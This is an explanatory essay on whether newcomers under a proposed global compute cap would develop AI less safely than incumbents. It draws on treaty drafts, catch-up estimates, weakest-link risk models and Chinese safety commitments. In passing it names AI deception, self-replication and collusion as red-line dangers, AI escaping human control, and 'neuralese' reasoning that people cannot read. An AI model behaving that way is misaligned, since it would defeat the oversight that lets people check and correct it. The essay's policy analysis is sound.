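# Would late entrants under a global compute cap develop AI less safely than incumbents?

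## Why a compute cap brings new developers to the frontier

A global compute cap is a proposed international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Its supporters hope to prevent, or at least delay, AI systems too powerful for people to control. So far the idea exists only in drafts. If governments adopted a cap, it would change who builds the most capable models. The leading companies would have to stop at the capped level, and the firms and countries behind them would catch up over some years. These newcomers might have smaller safety teams than the incumbents, do less testing, and answer to weaker regulators.

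Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A thousand H100s at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, though real training runs are considerably slower.

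A cap can be set on compute because developers can estimate it before a training run starts and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Limiting what a model can do would be more natural, but nobody knows that until the model exists. Miotti (2023) proposed an early version of a compute cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals also differ on whether exceeding the threshold should lead to oversight or a ban.

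### Two proposals

One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership with these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, no one may train a model.
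- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host state must report the run in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely.
- Further training of a finished model ("post-training") may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

This cap is below the compute used to train some models that already existed when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones with that much compute. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, so cost would exclude hardly any developers. The main barrier would be getting permission, which either inspector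 could refuse.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026 as part of a scenario called AI 2040, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped with some of the writing, the United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips. They would also track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They would then set a ceiling on how capable models may become and raise it together, until a long pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Other states would follow the same rules in return for access to the models, a share of the wealth and data centres on their own territory.

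Strictly speaking, then, Plan A caps capability, and training runs keep growing under it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, estimates that the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while the deal holds back software progress. Plan A is relevant here because it also brings many developers to a shared limit, which its designers want. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of its supplements, counts catch-up by other companies and countries as a benefit because it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. They would catch up mainly because nearly all research would be published. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, predicts an industry like carmaking or telecoms, with many providers in many countries.

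### How followers catch up

Any given level of AI gets cheaper to reach even without a cap. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of image recognition, where the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect. Normally it doesn't erode the leaders' advantage, because the same improvements also give the leaders more performance per dollar, and the leaders keep raising their spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, so a follower must also scale up quickly to avoid falling further behind.

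A cap removes that fivefold growth. A follower whose largest training run is a tenth of the size the cap allows would reach the cap in about seventeen months if it scaled up as fast as the leaders used to. If its budget stayed flat and it relied only on cheaper chips, whose performance per dollar Epoch AI finds rising 49% a year, it would need nearly six years. Either way it would catch up with the leaders, which it might never have done while they were still scaling. The cap is a legal ceiling, but Heim and Pilz describe something similar in markets with a natural performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where further gains are too small to matter and smaller developers catch up.

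A compute cap limits AI capabilities only imperfectly, because a developer held at a fixed number of FLOP can still train a better model by improving its algorithms and data. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Without research limits, the size threshold for monitoring chip clusters would have to fall at the same rate.

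More recent estimates of that trend are higher. In an essay from early 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train on the day a cap takes effect (the sum is only for illustration), and a follower wants to match its capability later. Combining the software estimate with the 49% yearly improvement in chips gives:

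| Yearly software gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | $670 million | $450 million |
| 2× | $336 million | $113 million |
| 10× (best guess) | $67 million | $4.5 million |
| 50× | $13 million | $0.2 million |

On the best guess, a modest start-up could afford a billion-dollar model in two years. The range is wide because the data are limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates near three- or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each capability level. Progress may also be slower under a cap than before it. Epoch AI points to experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times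 less in runs thirty times larger. If much of past "software progress" came from scaling up a few such ideas, part of that progress would end when the scaling stopped. And if a research ban like MIRI's held, the figures would be closer to the table's top row.

Copying works even under a research ban, because a follower can adopt methods that the leaders already use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Followers can also train on the outputs of a rival's model, a technique loosely called distillation. The paper concludes that copying narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably does not close it. Part of the reason is that even a perfect copyist needs perhaps three months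 for a new training run, and the leaders gain further ground in that time, though they would gain much less under a cap.

Incumbents would keep some advantages. A limit on each model doesn't restrict a company's total computing power, so a rich developer can run more experiments and serve more customers. MIRI's draft also lets incumbents keep their older, larger models, which no newcomer could legally reproduce at the same size. "Reaching the frontier" under a cap therefore means being able to train the most powerful new model the rules allow, which a late entrant could do while remaining a much smaller company.

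### Incumbents and likely entrants in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, are the clear incumbents. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its capability index in September, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data centre and Meta is building one that is more than twice as large, so both also have the hardware to count as incumbents.

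New or smaller firms in countries that already host advanced developers come next. Most are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Alibaba), and France's Mistral AI is another. They have far less compute than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even so, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months.

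Whether these firms are late entrants depends on how high the cap is. DeepSeek has already exceeded MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be an incumbent under that proposal. If the cap were set at the level of the largest American training runs of 2026, DeepSeek would be a late entrant, though it would reach the cap quickly.

New host states, where no developer has yet trained a model near the frontier and the government has never had to supervise one, are harder to name. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest actor would catch up with them in a couple of years. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought reports that under this plan, the share of the world's AI compute outside the two leading powers rises from 12% to 45% by 2040. A country with a data centre does not automatically have a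 developer. The obvious guesses for countries that might end up with both are the Gulf states, which have capital and cheap energy, and India, which has engineers.

### What there is to compare

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its own models, through its staff, tests, safeguards, security and rules for decisions. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which developers can read for signs of trouble. A developer might reject a more efficient design because its reasoning would be in a form no person can read. Researchers call the lost efficiency a safety tax, a term that covers any money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a model safer.

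Several incumbents have published parts of their practice as safety frameworks, which are policies that state what safeguards a developer will apply if tests find particular dangers. For example, a company might commit to tightening security before going further if tests show that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples, and outside groups now grade companies on such policies.

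A promise of that kind is worth little if nobody can do the measuring. This requires evaluation capacity, meaning the people, tools, compute and access needed to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues describe a demanding test suggested by one researcher, a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with a model's help. Anyone running it would need biologists, volunteers, secure premises and the developer's cooperation. A new company might have none of these, and its government might not either.

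Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to set rules for developers, check compliance and act on what it finds. Under MIRI's draft, each member state would have to know of every training run above 10²² FLOP on its territory before the run began, hand over the code and data for review, and halt any run that broke the limits. To do this, a state would need officials who understand training code and a law that lets them enter AI facilities.

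Developers also differ in whether they release open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can run and alter it. Heim and Pilz stress that such a release is irreversible. The company also gives up control over the model's safeguards, because users can train them away. DeepSeek released R1 this way, and several Chinese firms followed. Policies change quickly, though. Meta's chief executive argued publicly for open models in 2024, but by the spring of 2026 the company was backing away from that position.

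Views differ on whether late entrants under a cap would develop AI less safely than incumbents. One view is that late entrants could be a serious problem even if they are no less careful on average, because the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. A more hopeful view is that incumbents have already paid to develop and publish their safety methods, which followers can adopt at low cost. Others think a developer's incentives and the laws it works under may matter far more than when it entered.

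## The view that the least careful developer sets the risk

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast (Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*). The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so raising any other dyke achieves nothing. Protection like this is a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer contrasted it with summation goods, where contributions add up (the climate depends on the world's total emissions), and best-shot goods, where only the largest effort counts (one country could deflect an asteroid for everybody). If AI safety is a weakest-link good, incumbents' care will protect nobody once a careless developer reaches the same capabilities.

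On this view, late entrants could raise the risk even if they are as careful as incumbents on average. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort people make when each weighs the burden of that effort against the benefit of avoiding a failure. In a weakest-link system, nobody exceeds the level that suits the person with the least to gain relative to the burden, because extra effort would achieve nothing. Adding people whose burdens differ makes such a system less reliable, since any newcomer might be the new weakest link, but it makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable. If developers' care could be scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, the least careful of three developers would score 25 on average and the least careful of eight about 11, though the expected average would be 50 in both groups.

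The same theory is also hopeful in one respect, because it implies that nobody can free-ride. A resident of Anarchia who builds no dyke floods along with the neighbours. In a textbook version that Brooks quotes, two people can each pay 1 to contribute, and each gets 2 back only if both do. Neither gains by holding out if the other contributes. A late entrant would have reason to hold out only if safety cost it more than it cost the incumbents, or if it had less to lose. Both are plausible, because a start-up has to build a safety team from nothing on a smaller budget, and a trailing competitor may accept more danger for a chance of catching up.

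### Which harms have a weakest link

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply all three patterns to AI. They liken unsafe development to disease, which can start in one place and cross borders, and suggest giving priority to basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. Some harms fit the comparison better than others:

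- Misuse and theft come closest. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards, and a spy agency can steal from the developer with the weakest security. Under a cap many developers would have models of similar ability, so excellent safeguards at seven companies out of eight would hardly slow such people down.
- Loss of control over an AI system could harm everyone, wherever it started. But each developer brings its own chance of an accident, so the careful ones still keep the total down.
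- Fraud, deepfakes and bad medical advice add up across users. A careless company with few customers would cause only a small part of the damage.
- Safety research is mostly a best-shot good. AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI in the same class as asteroid defence, where one country often has reason enough to do the work for everyone. A careless developer would still have to apply the solution.

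The least careful developer could also set the commercial risk for all the others, even if no accident came close to a global catastrophe. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry", much as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged nuclear power. The careless firm would save money on safety while its competitors bore most of the losses from an accident, so the paper predicts that developers in general will take too little care. This gives incumbents a selfish reason to help late entrants with safety, or to demand that regulators keep them out.

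Brooks objects to the island story itself, because a nervous resident could build a dyke around all four sides of their own land, and then the neighbour's low dyke would no longer matter. For two residents, separate protection takes five lengths of dyke instead of the four needed for a shared one. The AI equivalent is defence. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their more advanced models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

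A cap makes this kind of defence harder. Once entrants have caught up, the incumbents no longer have better models to defend with, apart from any older, larger ones they are allowed to keep. They would still have more computing power, so they could run many more copies, which might be enough to keep software secure. But nobody can protect themselves alone against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control, and these harms are the reason to take the weakest-link view seriously.

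### Adding up the risks

Suppose three incumbents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. Now suppose five late entrants join them. The figures below are invented, and the ten-year column assumes nothing changes from year to year.

| Developers | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
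|---|---|---|
| Three incumbents at 1% each | 3.0% | 26% |
| The same, plus five entrants at 1% each | 7.7% | 55% |
| The same, plus five entrants at 3% each | 16.7% | 84% |
| The same, plus four entrants at 1% and one at 10% | 16.1% | 83% |

Five lax entrants raise the yearly risk by nearly 14 percentage points. Just under 5 of those points come from having more developers, and 9 come from the entrants being laxer than the incumbents. Training and inspection could remove the 9 points, but the other 5 would remain even if every entrant became as careful as an incumbent. To keep the yearly total at 5%, each of the five would have to cut its risk to about 0.4%, which would make it more than twice as careful as an incumbent. In the table's last row, the typical entrant is as safe as an incumbent, but a single reckless one adds about as much risk as five moderately lax ones.

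It's debatable whether an extra developer adds danger in this way. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both possibilities. The main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so a newcomer adds none unless competition makes everyone hurry. In the alternative version, each company carries its own fixed amount, so total risk rises with every company added, from one up to five. The truth is probably a mixture of the two. An entrant's training run is another chance for something to go wrong, and its weights are another set to guard, but customers who switch to it from an incumbent mostly move risk from one company to the other.

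The table also treats developers' failures as independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence can matter when a single system has several safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all fail in the same conditions.

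Across developers the effect is reversed, because a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. If eight developers each have a 1% chance of causing one, use the same safety methods and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, their combined risk is 1%, because the eight failures are one event. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 4.4%, compared with 7.7% for independent failures. With three incumbents at 1%, five entrants at 3% and complete overlap, the total is 3%, the same as the risk from a single entrant. The least careful developer therefore literally sets the risk only when failures overlap completely. The less they overlap, the more the careful developers also add to the total.

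Shared methods could therefore lower the total risk both by making entrants safer and by making failures coincide. But a flaw in the common method would affect all eight developers at once, which could cause a worse disaster and would leave nobody with a working alternative. Late entrants who copy incumbents' techniques or train on their models' outputs would probably inherit some of their flaws, but there is little research on how much failures overlap in practice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work connecting AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

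A careless developer's safeguards are also more likely to fail together. Dung and Mai list unwillingness or inability to pay a safety tax among the conditions that could defeat many different techniques. A company that lacks money or interest in safety is likely to skimp on all its safeguards at once, so several layers help it less than they help a careful company. This is a reason to think small differences in attitude could produce large differences in risk.

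In Varian's pure weakest-link case, a careless entrant would make incumbents careless too, because effort above the minimum is pointless. With independent risks, the temptation to be careless is much weaker. When an incumbent cuts its own yearly risk by one percentage point, the world's chance of getting through the year rises by 0.98 points if the only other developers are two incumbents, and by 0.84 points if there are also five lax entrants. The incumbent's care loses about a seventh of its value, which is too little to justify giving up on it.

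### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

So far the risks have been fixed percentages. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets them change over time for two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe per month, called the hazard, is:

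hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a model at level F. The speed at which capability rises is v, and k(F) × v is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the country's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a steady hazard of 1% a month gives H = 0.12 after a year and a probability of about 11%.

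A year of safety research at the leader's normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast. After two years at these rates, the leader's hazard at a given capability and speed is 13% of its original value, and the follower's is 36%, nearly three times as high.

If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If they pause capability work together for 24 months while continuing safety research, then resume, it is 7%. The 7% figure assumes that the follower stops posing a danger when the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader uses its AI to intervene. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The difference is so large because three-quarters of the hazard lies in the upper half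 of the capability range, which the follower continues through with much less safety knowledge.

The 79% supports the weakest-link view less than it appears to, because it depends on assumed inputs. The starting point, an 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader alone, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as an illustration. Gan also assumed the follower's half-rate of safety learning rather than measuring it. We can therefore use the model only to estimate how much it would matter if followers were less careful, not to find out whether they are.

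The follower is also a rival power with a national AI programme a few months behind the frontier, which makes it very different from a start-up in a country that has never hosted a developer. The pause is closer to Plan A, which includes a long pause followed by a restart, than to a lasting cap, because both countries later resume and go on to build AI better than any human scientist. Gan also assumes that training a model at a given capability level is as dangerous for the follower as for the leader, although a follower that trains such a model second could learn from what happened to the first. This assumption may overstate the danger from the follower.

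In the model, an agreement could also answer the weakest-link argument by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. For a 36-month pause, this requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, again assuming that the follower poses no danger once the leader finishes. The cut is about a third, but it is small in absolute terms because that assumption already removes most of the danger from the follower. When Gan doubles the length of the race to 36 months, the same pause without the requirement leaves a 10.3% risk, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the follower. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the total to 1.5%.

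Gan also reports results for the case where only the leader slows down and the follower stays dangerous until it finishes. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in that case under three assumptions about the follower's safety learning.

| What the leader does | Half the leader's normal rate | The leader's normal rate | Half the normal rate, plus half of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
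| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Puts 7.7% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

How well the follower learns about safety makes little difference in a full-speed race, because nobody has time to learn much, but it matters a great deal when the leader slows down. Borrowing half of the leader's safety progress then helps more than learning independently at the leader's normal rate. This is a reason for agreements to require incumbents to share their safety work. But even the lowest risk in the table is 35%, so on these assumptions sharing would still leave a very large risk.

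Matched safety research would also help an agreement to last. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a follower that secretly broke the rules would catch up faster the later it started. It would take 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, and under 6 months if it started after two years. Deterring this takes increasing monitoring, which after month 18.9 costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. If both sides do equal safety research, cooperation is safer and therefore worth more to them, so monitoring would stay worthwhile until month 25.5. To get that date, Gan applies the one-third cut in risk to a separate, chosen figure for how dangerous cooperation is, so the extra six and a half months are only illustrative.

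### Whether capped models are dangerous enough

This assumes that one careless developer with a capped model could cause a catastrophe. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, says the danger arises when many actors are able to deploy dangerous AI, have reasons to do so, and stay in that position for a substantial time. A cap that kept models harmless enough would remove the ability, and each developer's level of care would then hardly matter. In the earlier example, if every risk were a hundred times smaller, three incumbents and five lax entrants would together have a yearly risk of 0.18%. The entrants would still raise the total to about six times the incumbents' risk, but from a very low base. The remaining harms would mostly be summation harms such as fraud, where a small careless company does limited damage.

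The weakest-link argument therefore depends heavily on the level of the cap, and it is much stronger against Plan A than against MIRI's proposal. In Gan's model, a follower cannot cause a catastrophe until it can automate machine-learning engineering. If MIRI's limit, which some 2025 models already exceed, kept everyone below that level, careless entrants would add nothing to the total risk in the model. Plan A's long pause comes when AI is about as capable as top human experts, near the upper end of Gan's range, where most of the danger lies.

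Even a low cap that is safe when governments agree to it may become unsafe as algorithms improve, unless research restrictions like MIRI's hold in every country. Heim and Pilz also note that some dangerous models may never need much compute, such as specialised ones that predict how viral proteins interact with a host.

Incumbents would have used models at the capped level for some time before entrants reached it, but a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that such models are harmless. If three incumbents each had a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 94% chance of getting through two years without one, and even at 5% each the chance would be 74%. Incumbents would also have achieved that record with their own safeguards, and a late entrant might use different ones or release its model's weights.

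A low cap also lets in more developers. Thousands of companies could afford a million-dollar training run at MIRI's limit if inspectors allowed it. Three hundred developers with a yearly risk of 0.01% each have the same combined risk, 3.0%, as three with a risk of 1% each. Inspectors would have to keep the risk that low at three hundred companies, many of them in countries with no experience of supervising AI.

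## The view that safety methods spread cheaply to followers

On this view, three hundred new developers could use the safety methods that incumbents had already worked out instead of each inventing their own. The late entrants could therefore start with better safety practice than the incumbents had when first training equally capable models.

A safety method costs far more to find than to reuse, partly because whoever finds it also pays for the attempts that failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technique for catching deceptive models costs $50 million to find and $1 million to apply. Eight developers working separately would spend $408 million in total. If one of them published the technique, the total would fall to $58 million, and a late entrant would pay only $1 million.

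A company that invents a safety method also loses less by sharing it than it would by sharing most other research. Publishing a cheaper way to train models helps rivals undercut the company, whereas publishing a way to stop models helping with bioweapons loses it hardly any customers and may prevent a rival's accident that would have hurt everyone. Sharing some safety methods does help rivals compete, because those methods also make models better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

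A cap would probably make it easier for late entrants to reuse incumbents' safety methods. Plan A warns that safety research may transfer poorly between stages of AI development. For example, a long period of safety research before the transformer was invented might have been mostly wasted. But a late entrant under a cap would build models about as capable as ones that incumbents had already run for years, so the incumbents' methods and experience of what goes wrong should mostly apply. They would apply less well if the entrant chose a very different design.

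However, followers who copy a safety method still face the safety tax. If a safeguard makes a model 10% slower, a follower's model slows by 10% too, even though the follower didn't have to develop the safeguard. Easy copying therefore lets late entrants be as safe as incumbents, but doesn't necessarily give them an incentive to be.

### What has spread since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They also promised to publish safety frameworks setting out red lines and what they would do if they reached them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16, though MLex (2025) reported that another, 01.AI,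 had joined by February 2025.

Seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, but not Moonshot. Each company promised to appoint a safety team and a responsible leader, to have experts attack its models before release ("red-teaming"), to protect its data and infrastructure, and to tell the public about its models' limits and risks.

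Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to the Seoul text. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) takes this as good evidence that Seoul inspired them. The Chinese version adds a promise about safeguards for open-source releases, which suits an industry that publishes many of its models. But it has no equivalent of Seoul's red lines. Signatories set their own "realistic" risk baselines, and the commitment on testing names fields such as education, healthcare and finance, but not weapons or loss of control. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

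In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutions, released a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds promises to guard against misuse in high-risk situations and to exchange safety practices with other countries. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, counted 22 signatories in its newsletter's *Special Edition* (2025), the original 17 and five more. According to another account, DeepSeek was missing from the second round, so the count may include original signatories that did not sign again.

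Voluntary promises can matter more in China than in the West because the state is more closely involved in them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that organised the commitments, belongs to the industry ministry. Singer notes that CAICT's work with the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid foundations for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

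The closest Chinese counterpart to an incumbent's safety framework also appeared in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI. It sets red lines, and earlier warning levels, for these dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- deception, self-replication and collusion by AI systems

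The lab then tested 18 models, Chinese and foreign, against those limits. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that it used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. This largely fits the view that safety methods spread cheaply, since a follower took the list of risks, the policy's structure and the testing tools from abroad and added its own work. However, the framework was written for other developers to use, and a research institute can adopt a red line more easily than a company with a product to sell.

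### Signing and doing

According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by autumn 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying out China's own commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show what any one company did. In November 2025, nearly a year after companies first signed those commitments, CAICT reported that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

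Practice has changed since then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zhipu AI, now known abroad as Z.ai, announced that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on offensive hacking with Kimi, Moonshot's model. Moonshot had signed neither version of the Chinese commitments, so signing is a poor guide to conduct for non-signers as well as signers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation to companies to register for a 2026 round of safety assessments, which could provide evidence missing from the written promises.

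These steps still fall short of the promise companies made at Seoul to publish a framework with red lines and a plan for what to do if a model reaches them. Two weeks is also a short delay for a release that nobody can reverse.

The incumbents' own frameworks have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies made these changes as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have influenced them as much as imitation did.

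So far, the safety practices that are easiest to adopt have spread furthest. Chinese companies adopted much of the language of the Seoul commitments within seven months, and anyone can download the evaluation tool Inspect. A rule that might stop a profitable release is much harder for a company to accept, and followers have been slow to adopt one. The incumbents' own frameworks are often vague about when to stop, so followers that copied them exactly would often be vague too.

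### Total research transparency

Companies now choose what to publish and what to leave out. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, a policy its designers call total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but the ones for training and experiments would stand together on campuses that American and Chinese auditors monitor. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides the information there into three stores:

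- **Secret:** model weights, activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it runs), some training data and some training settings. No person could view these directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **Open on site:** everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.
- **Public:** a record of all information that enters or leaves the site. Anyone could request material from the second store, and a free copy of whatever left would go online.

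An upload limit of about one megabyte per second would make it harder to smuggle out weights, but it is only one layer of protection. At that speed, 100 megabytes of training code would leave in under two minutes. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly four months even if it used the whole connection. Astral Codex Ten mentions decades, which would require a far larger model or a slower connection.

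Members of the public could buy computing time on the campuses and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as company researchers. Finished models would run in separate data centres that send customers only the models' answers. Operators would log risky uses, such as pathogen research or building robots, while most ordinary use could stay private.

A newcomer under these rules would have to pay for computing power and build the large private datasets that the public record leaves out, but it could take most of the method from that record. Agreed limits on the pace of progress would give it time to catch up. Plan A therefore expects many providers in many countries. It favors this outcome because a few companies, or one government, could otherwise use the best AI systems to dominate everyone else.

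Open research would also change how countries regulate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single global regulator. Without transparency, a regulator has to either hold secrets it can't discuss or rely on blunt rules, such as a compute cap. If research were open, a new regulator in Brazil could read the American rules, look at the experiments behind them and negotiate over any differences. It could also use risk analyses by academics and rival companies, so it would need less evaluation capacity of its own.

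Seeing another country's rules is easier than judging whether they are adequate. One critic of the plan imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on a dataset meant to make its model more pleasant to use. India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable, but the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct the work. The American regulator is already handling complaints about several other countries' models. Openness would have revealed the problem, but someone would still need the staff and authority to resolve it.

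Plan A also expects transparency to make companies more willing to give up some performance or money for safety. One example is "neuralese", a design whose reasoning people can't read. Companies now have a reason to research it in case a rival does so first. If every company could see and copy the result, the inventor would gain only a brief advantage. Transparency would also let governments that banned the design check that nobody was using it. The argument works less well for savings that don't depend on a secret, because a company that cuts its testing staff keeps the money even if everyone knows.

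The designers admit that openness could discourage some safety research. A company might avoid looking for bad behaviour in its models if it had to publish whatever it found. They also expect resistance from leading companies and from much of the US government.

### What outsiders can learn now

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and ran the process behind its Frontier Risk Report. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supports total research transparency because METR could ask so little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but METR had to show in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask the companies whether they used neuralese, and all four said no, but it could not ask them to describe their training processes in detail, which might have revealed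 dangers nobody had thought of.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material. Once wider discussion was possible, people raised considerations the group had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

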